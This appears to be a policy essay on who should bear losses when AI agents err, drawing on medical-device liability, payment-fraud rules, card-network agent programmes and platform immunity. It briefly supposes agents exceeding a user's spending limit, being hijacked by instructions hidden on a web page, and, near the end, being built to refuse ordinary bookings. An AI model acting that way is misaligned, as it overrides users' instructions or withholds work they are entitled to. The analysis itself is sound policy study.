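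Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by how often incident reports linked them to deaths and injuries. Companies also filed more patents related to safety. But companies aren't sued at random. A company whose device has injured many patients might make the next one safer even if nobody sued, because doctors would otherwise stop buying from it. Galasso and Luo support their finding of a slowdown with good checks, including one that uses the drop in lawsuits after *Riegel*, but their finding on safety relies more on comparing devices from before litigation with later ones.

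They also describe their 2017 study of doctors' liability. In states that made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell compared with other states. Doctors use these devices, so in this case less liability for users led to less invention by makers. This is probably because doctors who might have to pay for a patient's injury want equipment that makes injuries less likely, and companies try to supply it.

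This study is the best evidence here against the idea that user liability weakens makers' incentives. It fits Shavell's result for well-informed customers, since doctors and hospitals buy the same kinds of equipment repeatedly and see what happens to their patients. A traveller who uses an AI agent to book three hotels a year learns much less about it. The study also counted patents, not all of which are for safety features.

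### The jaw implant lawsuits and DuPont

Liability can also fall on a supplier that neither designs the final product nor sells it to patients. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay.

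DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over a material that had earned it about five cents per implant, or a few thousand dollars in total. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. Many of the suppliers that stayed demanded strong indemnity clauses and proof that the buyer had the money or insurance to honour them.

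Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had prompted most of the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. A shortage of materials is a more likely cause than patients' fear of implants, because American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which faced similar demand but had better access to foreign suppliers.

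In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused. Their study shows that misplaced liability can stop useful products, but not whether patients were worse off overall.

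Galasso and Luo write that the same thing could happen in AI, because start-ups often depend on large suppliers and may go bankrupt when sued. A model developer that sells access to hundreds of small agent companies is in a somewhat similar position to DuPont. If one of those companies damaged a guesthouse's booking system and then went bankrupt, the guesthouse's lawyer would try to recover the loss from the model's developer.

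The comparison is weaker on control. DuPont sold a general-purpose material, told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgement, and did not design the jaw joint. A model developer decides how its model behaves when an instruction is ambiguous, and that decision may be what went wrong. DuPont could also stop supplying implant makers with little loss of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents of their own and would lose much more by leaving that market, so they would probably raise prices or tighten their terms first. A company that supplies a mapping or search tool to agents for a fraction of a cent per use is more like DuPont.

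### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can assign liability rules at random and measure how much care people take. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with students at the University of Jena in Germany. Participants first earned their starting money by adding up numbers, so that they would think of it as their own.

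The students then made decisions as a "firm" with 40 units of money. In each of five rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money. The firm could pay one unit to cut that chance to 1%. They played the five rounds twice and learned only at the end of each set whether they had been the firm or the victim.

The other student had 30 units in some sessions and 50 in others. With no liability, the firm lost nothing in an accident. Under strict liability, it had to compensate the victim as far as it could, and under negligence, only if it had skipped the safety payment that round. A purely selfish firm would never pay for safety without liability and would always pay under either of the other rules, but the students didn't always follow this pattern.

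| Rule | Selfish firm | Students, victim loses 30 | Students, victim loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 100% | 69% | 72% |

*Share of decisions in which the firm paid for safety*

Liability made people take more care, but the effect was much smaller than theory predicts, and people took a fair amount of care without it. The difference between the effects of strict liability and negligence was too small to be meaningful. Angelova and colleagues also asked the students how selfish they were. Without liability, students who called themselves selfish paid for safety less often than the others, and liability removed most of that difference.

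The experiment is weak evidence that many developers would build safeguards without being liable, because the students knew that a real person in the room might lose money because of them, and that they might turn out to be the victim themselves. A company's managers have shareholders and competitors to think about, and will never meet the guesthouse owner. The financial reward for care was also small. Under strict liability with a loss of 30, paying one unit saved the firm an expected 1.2 units, which may be why so many students didn't pay.

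In the sessions where the victim lost 50, the firm never had enough money to pay in full, yet students took about as much care as when the firm could pay. This is only weak evidence against Shavell's argument that people who can't pay for the harm they cause take too little care. With these numbers, the safety payment is worthwhile under strict liability for any firm with more than 25 units, and every firm had at least 35.

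*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* describes an experiment in which two firms jointly cause harm and may be unable to pay their shares. Limited funds led to too little spending on safety, and the best way to divide liability depended on how much each firm could pay. This is relevant to a start-up that builds its agent on a large company's model, since an equal split might leave half the loss with a company that has no money.

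Results from other experiments differ on whether strict liability or negligence works better. Angelova and colleagues contrast their result with a 1990 study by Kornhauser and Schotter, in which an accident cost the injurer money but hurt nobody else. Over 35 rounds, people under a well-set negligence rule took a steady amount of care, while people under strict liability took too much at first and too little by the end. In *Laws and Norms*, strict liability seemed to do more than negligence to make people consider strangers' losses. The researchers made some participants' penalties too weak to make harmful choices unprofitable, because they wanted to see how the law interacts with people's sense of what is right. The experiments agree that people take more care when they may have to pay, which matters more here than their differences.

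### How far the findings apply to AI agents

The aircraft study gives some reason to expect that users who bear losses will take more care. But Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. Pilots also have a great deal of control over their own safety, since they decide whether to fly at night or in poor weather and when to have the engine inspected. A user who is liable for an agent's mistakes may read the confirmation screen more carefully or set a lower spending limit, but cannot retrain the model.

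An AI agent's developer can also change the product overnight for every customer after the sale. Helland and Tabarrok could separate pilots' care from manufacturers' care only because manufacturers were not redesigning 1975 planes in 1995. If a law moved losses from AI developers to users, users might become more careful and developers less careful, so total accidents could rise or fall. If accidents fell, a researcher would not know which group had caused the drop unless the developer had kept a record of what it changed and when.

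Developers of AI agents have less excuse than device makers for leaving a known problem in place, because they can update their products more freely. Gibson Dunn (2008), in a note on *Riegel*, explains that a device maker may not depart from the design and labelling the FDA approved. A developer that learns its agent confuses places with the same name can, within the week, make the agent ask the user which destination they mean.

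A developer's lawyers may hesitate to approve a new safeguard during a lawsuit, however. Galasso and Luo note that redesigning a product while a case is under way can help the other side argue that the original was defective. American states differ on whether a court may hear such evidence, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before making changes. This could delay even a safeguard that takes an afternoon to write. The delay would matter more for agents than for catheters because the flawed version may handle thousands of bookings in the meantime.

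Agents also produce detailed logs, which ought to make their mistakes easier to trace than mechanical failures. Whether the logs strengthen liability depends on who can read them. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept incident reports for about 100 categories of device in a separate database that the public could not see. Galasso and Luo used this database to show that public information about incidents makes lawsuits more likely. Most agent logs are likewise closed to injured outsiders.

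Horvath argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that lawsuits also push makers to investigate and disclose the risks of their products, even though doing so costs them money. If the traveller had no claim against the developer, the developer would have less reason to find out how often its agent picks the wrong city. Users who were supposed to judge the risk for themselves would then have even less information.

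The biggest difference from AI agents is that regulators examined the aircraft and devices in these studies before they were sold. Device makers that gained protection from *Riegel* still had to satisfy the FDA, and makers of small planes still had to satisfy the FAA. No agency gives a hotel-booking agent a comparable review before its release. Protecting its developer from lawsuits would therefore remove a larger share of the outside pressure to make the product safe than the same protection did for a catheter maker.

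Congress also made aircraft makers' protection depend partly on their honesty with the FAA. A similar law could remove an AI developer's protection if it hid known failures, but this would require an agency with the authority to demand records of those failures and the staff to understand them.

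## Payment fraud and the rules on who bears the loss

A bank customer who finds an unexplained cash withdrawal on a statement is in much the same position as the traveller with a room in Florida. The records show a valid transaction, and only the company that runs the system can find out what went wrong. Banks, courts and regulators have argued over who should bear these losses since the 1980s. The rules have varied between countries and over time, so they offer some evidence of what companies do when they have to pay for their systems' mistakes.

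### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared how different countries handled these disputes when cash machines were fairly new. His *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes the leading American case, in which Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Citibank claimed that she must have made them because its system was infallible. The judge ruled that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Afterwards, US banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud, as Anderson explains in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993).

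British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a housewife's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe her, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. Another bank had a police constable prosecuted for attempted deception after he queried six withdrawals worth £460. A court convicted him, although the bank had not properly investigated his case or at least 150 similar disputes. A higher court later cleared him.

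Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) says that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove the bank wrong, became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

The difference in spending is surprising, since a bank that has to pay for fraud should have more reason to invest in preventing it. Anderson's evidence was that British banks protected customers' PINs with special hardware, while most US banks encrypted them in software. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the hardware mainly to point to it when fighting customers' claims. US banks would have gained only whatever security it added, and they generally didn't think it was worth buying. Agent developers might similarly favour action logs because they could use them to dispute users' claims.

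Most of the frauds Anderson found were crude. Two men stood in cash-machine queues, watched people type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A New York bank had lost more than $80,000 to the same trick several years earlier. The main British victim could have stopped it by leaving the full account number off its receipts, but did so only in mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television. A bank that dismisses complaints as lies also loses its best information about what is wrong with its system.

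That makes Anderson's explanation plausible, but a comparison of a few countries can't prove it, because they differed in many ways besides the burden of proof, including how their machines worked. Italy had the worst card forgery in the survey, at almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover, and Anderson blamed fake machines and real ones that were offline, not the liability rule. The 2001 paper gives no figures for the American and British fraud rates. The evidence on spending covers one kind of equipment, not whole security budgets. Anderson also did much of the research as an expert for customers suing British banks, so he probably came across more bad banks than good ones.

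The explanation also came after the observation. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls being puzzled by the spending gap until the economist Hal Varian suggested that it was due to moral hazard, with British banks getting lazy because the law shielded them. A rule change within one country would have been a better test. Britain's banks adopted a code in the early 1990s that nominally put the burden of proof on them, but Anderson called the change cosmetic. Banks thought they had met the burden by stating that their computers were working and they knew of no fraud at that time and place.

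Anderson's figures weaken the common objection that refunds invite false claims. British bankers predicted a surge of such claims if they paid whenever a customer complained. In the United States, where banks did pay, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. That figure covers dishonest customers, though, and is little evidence of whether honest ones became more careless with their cards.

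### Limits on what American customers can lose

In the United States, Regulation E limits how much consumers can owe for unauthorized debit card payments and other electronic transfers from their accounts. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. A customer who reports later can owe up to $500. If a thief took $300 in the first two days and $700 the following week, that customer would usually owe $500 and the bank would bear the rest. Customers who don't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can lose whatever the thief takes after that, if a prompt report would have prevented it.

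The limit for credit cards is simpler. The federal statute, reproduced on govinfo, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50.

Customers therefore have a reason to report theft quickly, which they are in a good position to do, but carelessness alone doesn't increase their share of the loss. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that customers who write their PIN on their debit card keep the same protection, and that a bank can't remove that protection by contract. No such ban applies to an agent developer's "as is" terms when the complaint is that the agent chose badly.

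### Chip cards and where the fraud went

Until October 2015, when a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the bank that had issued the original usually paid. The card networks then shifted the loss to whichever side, the bank's or the shop's, had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could only swipe it, the shop's side paid.

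Shops bought new terminals. Visa counted about 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million at the end of 2018, and it reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had upgraded. Visa was promoting the technology and banks were sending out chip cards in the same years, so the liability rule may not be the only cause. Still, few shops would have replaced working terminals that quickly without a reason.

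Some of the fraud moved to remote card payments, such as online purchases. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Growth in online shopping accounts for part of that increase. Total card fraud was higher a year after the change than before it.

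The safeguard that spread was also narrow. Most US banks issued chip cards that didn't require a PIN, so the chip stopped criminals from copying cards but not from using stolen ones. Under a similar rule for AI agents, developers would pay for losses only if their agents had no confirmation screen. They would probably add confirmation screens and few other safeguards.

### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

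Many victims of fraud in Britain send the money themselves, for example because someone posing as a bank employee has told them to move it to a "safe" account. Banks could treat these payments as authorised because the customer had ordered them. Some banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but not consistently. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The receiving firm, which holds the fraudster's account, previously had much less to lose by opening it.

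The rule leaves customers some reason to be careful. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund and can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable. According to the regulator, firms refunded 86% of the money lost in claims that the rule covered in its first three months.

It is less clear that the refunds reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 20% fewer cases of this kind in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. Losses fell by only about 2%, to £451 million, and in the first half of 2025 they were 12% higher than a year earlier. It is also hard to separate the rule's effect from that of other changes made at about the same time. The regulator extended a requirement to check that the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, and a new law gave banks more time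 to hold suspicious payments. The name check is quite close to what the traveller needed, because it compares what a customer intended with what is about to happen.

The rule excludes payments abroad, so fraudsters can get around it by having victims send money to foreign accounts. Companies whose websites fraudsters use to find victims also pay nothing under the rule, although UK Finance traces roughly seven in ten cases to online sources. Banks, which can refuse a payment but can't take down a fake advertisement, have complained about this for years.

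### Is an agent's mistaken purchase "unauthorized"?

The American caps apply only to unauthorised payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines these as transfers made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, from which the consumer receives no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. According to the official comment, a consumer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission given.

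A banker's question in BankersOnline's *Bank Obligation/Liability Charges Under Reg E* shows how strict this rule is. A customer gave her daughter her card details to pay legal fees and nothing else, but the daughter also used them to bail her boyfriend out of jail. The bank didn't have to refund the bail payment because the mother had willingly handed over the details.

The traveller who gives an agent a debit card is probably in the mother's position. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, treats this as largely settled: a user who hands credentials to someone else, "human or AI", generally can't recover the money from the bank. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by another law firm, is more cautious, saying that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the purchase may not count as unauthorised under current interpretations.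 Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. The wording of the exception supports Goodwin's view, but regulators have not yet applied the exception to an AI agent.

The definition fits AI agents awkwardly because an unauthorised transfer has to come from a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If a court treats the agent as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's, the consumer made the payment. If it decides that the developer made the payment, the developer is an organisation to which the consumer furnished access. The consumer loses either way. Even the shopper who told an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it might lose if the agent already had the card.

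The user has a better case if a criminal hijacks the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a web page. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that consumers who are tricked into revealing their account details have not furnished them. It also treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief hacks into someone's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. A hijacked agent looks a lot like a hacked phone. The bank could reply that the agent, not the thief, held the card details and made the payment. If the user won, the bank would bear a loss caused by a weakness in the developer's defences.

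Credit cards protect the user a little more. Govinfo's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder has given outsiders good reason to think someone has permission, so an agent with the user's card will usually seem to have it. But Goodwin explains that cardholders can also dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. An honest dispute over the hotel would probably fail, because the hotel was ready to provide the room the agent had booked. Goodwin expects some customers who regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem anyway, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

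FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* calls purchases like the traveller's "misauthorized" because the agent followed its configured rules but didn't do what the user expected. This category has never mattered much in payment law, because a thief using a stolen card isn't trying to follow the cardholder's instructions.

Developers that run their own payment wallets might come under Regulation E themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counts a company as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account, such as a mobile wallet, and agrees with the consumer to provide transfers. Such a company has to investigate errors that customers report, so it would have to look into the traveller's complaint even if it owed no refund because the payment counted as authorised. British banks avoided investigating such complaints for years.

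### What the card networks' agent programmes say

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An agent that uses it sends the shop a signed message. According to Visa, the message indicates that the agent is trusted and wants to look at or buy a particular product. This helps the shop tell a shopping agent from a malicious bot, but the protocol doesn't determine who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing.

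Visa went further with a new framework for agent payments, which *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates to 18 April 2026. Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to merchants, describes the October edition of the rules in its guide *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). An agent provider must check the cardholder's identity and consent, make only purchases that meet the cardholder's criteria, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the programme. But cardholders are responsible for whatever the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", a phrase quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

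These rules are hard to reconcile when an agent exceeds its limits. If the traveller sets a maximum of $500 and the agent spends $600, the provider has broken Visa's rule, yet the cardholder is responsible for what the agent did. Chargeflow notes that Visa doesn't tell card issuers how to weigh the cardholder clause in a dispute and has created no separate procedure for agents. Disputes still follow the ordinary rules for online purchases, and the merchant usually pays if it loses. For fraud claims, the loss can move to the card issuer if the payment went through an authenticated agent programme.

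Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them in 2026. Mastercard deals with agents through separate products, such as Agent Pay, which ties a payment credential to a registered agent. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for the card networks, published a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026. The framework would store a record of what the consumer approved, but Chargeflow found nothing in it about disputes or liability. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the division of losses as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud.

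American Express has made the most generous promise to users. Its Agent Purchase Protection, announced in April 2026, covers eligible cardholders for charges caused by a registered agent's mistake if the cardholder approved the agent and the agent sent a signed record of what it was supposed to buy. So the traveller might get the $600 back. The announcement doesn't say whether the hotel would keep its money. If American Express bears these losses itself, it will have a good reason to stop registering agents that make such mistakes.

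By contrast, under OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet, the company doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to, according to Chargeflow. The wallet does ask for approval again if a key detail, such as the merchant or the amount, changes before checkout.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen debit card | The bank, above the customer's $50 or $500 |
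| An agent with the user's debit card books the wrong hotel | The user |
| The user disputes an agent's credit-card purchase as not delivered as agreed | The merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the user |
| A registered agent makes a mistake with an eligible American Express card | American Express or the merchant |
| An agent pays the wrong seller in a digital currency with no right of reversal | The user |

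### Pressure on the developer

The developer doesn't appear in the table's second column. This is the biggest difference from cash machines, where the American rule put losses on banks, which could change the system's design and procedures. Moving the traveller's loss to the Florida hotel would protect the traveller, but the hotel can't retrain the agent. Moore and Anderson (2011), in a survey of security economics research, argue that the law should give whoever can fix the problem an incentive to do so.

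Merchants can pass some of the pressure on to developers. Chargeflow reports that, in several regions, Visa's monitoring programme can flag a merchant that has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, if they amount to at least 1.5% of its online Visa sales. Disputes over agents' purchases count towards both thresholds, so a merchant near them might block an agent that causes too many disputes. Goodwin notes that large merchants can make the agent's provider accept the risk by contract, while smaller ones are less likely to have that leverage. A developer might therefore pay for its agent's mistaken purchase from a national chain but not for one from a small hotel.

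The user can also make a claim against the developer. Payment law leaves that claim to contract and general legal principles. Goodwin thinks the result will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In one of its examples, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated limits but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never said the connection had to be workable, because no human travel agent would need to be told.

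Uncertainty about such claims already affects the advice developers receive. Goodwin recommends that they have their agents pause for approval when a merchant or amount is unusual, and warn users about unfavourable terms before buying. It also admits that making users review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. A developer that expects to win most disputes, or never to face them, will probably give more weight to the product's appeal than to reducing risk.

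A developer could also avoid card disputes by using another payment method. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay automatically in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Payments settle immediately, and neither the user nor a bank has a right to reverse them. Some stablecoin companies can freeze or unwind a payment, but they usually wait for a request from a court or the police, so this doesn't help a user whose agent booked the wrong hotel room.

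None of these payment rules helps the guesthouse whose website an agent overloaded, since it isn't disputing a payment. Its problem resembles the attacks in 2000 that Anderson discusses, in which attackers used other people's computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking someone else. He proposed charging the operators of the networks the traffic came from, because they could press their customers to install protective software or supply it themselves. An agent developer whose servers direct each step has an easier job than those operators did, because it can limit how many requests its agents send.

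## Platform immunity and what platforms did under it

For harm that people cause by posting online, Congress chose nearly the opposite of Varian's proposal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, leaves people liable for what they post but mostly shields the services that carry their posts. If a reviewer falsely accuses the guesthouse's owner of stealing from guests, the owner can sue the reviewer but not the review site.

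### A rule meant to encourage moderation

Section 230 was a response to two lawsuits. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York judge treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as the publisher of anonymous messages that accused a brokerage of fraud, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not reviewing what its customers posted. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, then members of the House of Representatives, wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty for moderating.

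The main clause of *47 U.S. Code § 230* bars treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects a service that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable. A service can delete some posts without becoming responsible for the ones it leaves up.

Cox and Wyden expected services to moderate because customers, especially parents, would want them to. Shavell's well-informed customers get safe products in roughly the same way, without suing anyone. Congress also found, in *47 USCS § 230*, that online services gave users "a great degree of control over the information that they receive". That reasonably described choosing websites in 1996, but it fits less well with an AI agent, whose user sees a few settings and a final screen.

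Courts soon extended the protection to services that knew about a harmful post. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the ads, but at one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to the company repeatedly. A federal appeals court rejected his lawsuit against it in 1997. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, services would delete whatever anyone complained about and would have less reason to monitor their sites. Nobody ever identified the poster, so Zeran recovered nothing.

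Section 230 puts responsibility on the user more completely than any other rule discussed so far. The statute that binds the traveller to the Florida hotel leaves the traveller free to claim the $600 from the agent's developer, but Section 230 blocks the equivalent claim against the service, even when the service knew of the harm and the user cannot be found. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) lists exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims.

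In the same August 2026 decision, the court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. A service that fails to get a case dismissed early usually has to wait until after the trial to appeal. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the cost of these lawsuits will push services, including ones much poorer than Meta, to take down users' speech. Mike Masnick wrote on Techdirt that early dismissal was the main benefit of the law. If they are right, legal costs put some pressure on a company even in cases it would eventually win.

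### Why immune companies moderated anyway

Platforms did build large moderation systems. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán note in *Moderating Without Censuring* that YouTube has officially banned hate speech since at least 2006 and Facebook since at least 2012. In 2021 Facebook said it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on them since 2016. Those figures cover security as well as moderation, but they are far too large for a token effort.

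In *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick traced the moderation rules at several platforms partly to their lawyers' belief in free speech and a sense of corporate responsibility. She also found a commercial reason for moderation, since people leave sites they find unpleasant. Advertisers also influence platforms. In 2017, several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after *The Times* of London found their advertisements beside extremist videos. Within weeks, YouTube restricted which videos could carry advertisements. This solved the advertisers' problem, but videos without advertisements could still harm people.

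Twitter's case shows how easily a company can reverse this kind of moderation, even with no change to Section 230. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it cut its trust and safety staff by about 30%, according to a January 2024 report by Australia's online safety regulator. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Pressure from advertisers is supposed to replace liability, but Musk was willing to bear it.

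Critics point to services that ignored abuse they knew about. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Herrick and others made about 100 complaints to Grindr. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Grindr. According to Herrick's lawyers, a rival app where the same thing had happened removed the fake profiles and blocked the man who made them.

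Both apps had the same immunity, so it can't explain the difference between them. Immunity left the decision to Grindr, and Herrick had little influence over that decision because he no longer used the app. He was in much the same position as the guesthouse owner.

The evidence on each side is selective. Companies publish their moderation budgets, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst failures. Neither shows what the same platforms would have done if they had been liable, so platforms' responses to rules that gave them more responsibility are more informative.

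### Germany's deadline for removing posts

Section 230 did not protect social media companies in Germany. Under European law, they could already be held liable for illegal posts they knew about and failed to remove. But in a German test in early 2017, YouTube deleted 90% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The German government concluded that voluntary self-regulation had failed, according to Eurozine's *No freedom to hate*.

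The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and less obvious ones generally within seven days. Companies that repeatedly failed to comply risked fines of up to €50 million. The law made platforms responsible for running a removal system, while the people who wrote the posts remained liable for them.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, measured the law's effects with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a heavily affected group with the change in a less affected one. They found that far-right users' tweets about refugees became about 4% less toxic. In the 2024 version, they also reported that people used the moderated platforms more after the law. To measure offline effects, they compared towns by how many people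 followed the far-right party Alternative for Germany on Facebook. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% after the law for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use.

The effect is small, but it concerns real-world harm to outsiders, which few studies of online rules measure. A general fall in hate crime across Germany would not explain this result, but it could be explained by a fall that was steeper in far-right towns for some other reason, so the online result is more secure.

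The law also gave companies a reason to discourage complaints. In the first half of 2018, Facebook received complaints about 1,704 posts through its NetzDG form, while YouTube and Twitter each received more than 200,000 complaints. Facebook's form was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for leaving many complaints out of its published figures. A law that required agent developers to respond to reported mistakes would give them the same reason to make reporting difficult.

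In that half-year YouTube removed 27% of the reported items and Twitter about 11%, so companies did not simply delete everything people complained about. But the fines applied only to companies that removed too little. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests that platforms could use language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, which would distort discussion less. Similarly, a booking agent could ask which Naples the traveller means instead of refusing to book.

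### The 2018 exception for sex trafficking

In the United States, the classified-advertising site Backpage became the best-known example of a service using immunity to avoid liability. Courts dismissed civil claims against it under Section 230. A Senate investigation then reported in 2017 that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. In March 2018 Congress passed a law that created an exception to that immunity for certain sex-trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The president signed it on 11 April.

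Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of the bill passing Congress, saying it could not keep the section open without putting its other services at risk. It removed a whole category of mostly lawful posts because checking each one would have been expensive and a mistake might have been ruinous.

There was much less evidence of direct legal benefits. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the law in June 2021 and found that prosecutors had brought one case under the new criminal provision. One person had sought civil damages under the new provisions, and a court had dismissed the claim. The office also reported that the market had split up and that some sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for the police to obtain evidence.

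The review came only three years after the law passed, and few prosecutions could mean that the threat was working. But the FBI had seized Backpage five days before the president signed the law. Prosecutors had used older criminal statutes, to which Section 230 had never applied, so the case against Backpage, the most notorious offender, is poor evidence that the exception was necessary. The main lesson for agents is how a company reacts to a serious but vaguely defined risk. For example, a developer that feared liability for any purchase of an illegal product might turn off all purchases from small shops.

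### Copyright complaints and excessive removal

Copyright has always fallen outside Section 230. Under a 1998 law, a service avoids damages for its users' infringement if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied how this works in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They interviewed services and copyright owners, then took a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million that companies had sent over six months. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search.

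In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests would have targeted the wrong material. In the same sample, 28.4% of requests had features that raised clear questions about their validity, such as possible fair use. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% were questionable, though the share fell to about 36% when one person who had sent many of them was excluded.

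These are shares of requests, not removals. Google rejects some requests, and a questionable one may turn out to be valid. Smaller services told Urban, Karaganis and Schofield that they often removed material when they were unsure, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. If a page earns a service ten cents a year and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the maximum award, the expected cost of keeping it is $150, so the service removes it even though it is almost certainly lawful.

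Liability could give agent developers a similar incentive to refuse too much. A developer that pays for every bad purchase but nothing for a needless refusal would spend least on insurance by building an agent that does very little. However, a traveller notices at once when an agent refuses to book a hotel and can switch to another, whereas the people harmed by excessive removal are mostly readers who never learn that a page is missing. Developer liability should therefore cause less over-refusal among paying customers than copyright law causes over-removal. The risk is greater for rare requests, such as a booking by someone whose unusual name resembles one on a fraud list, because the developer loses almost no revenue when those customers leave.

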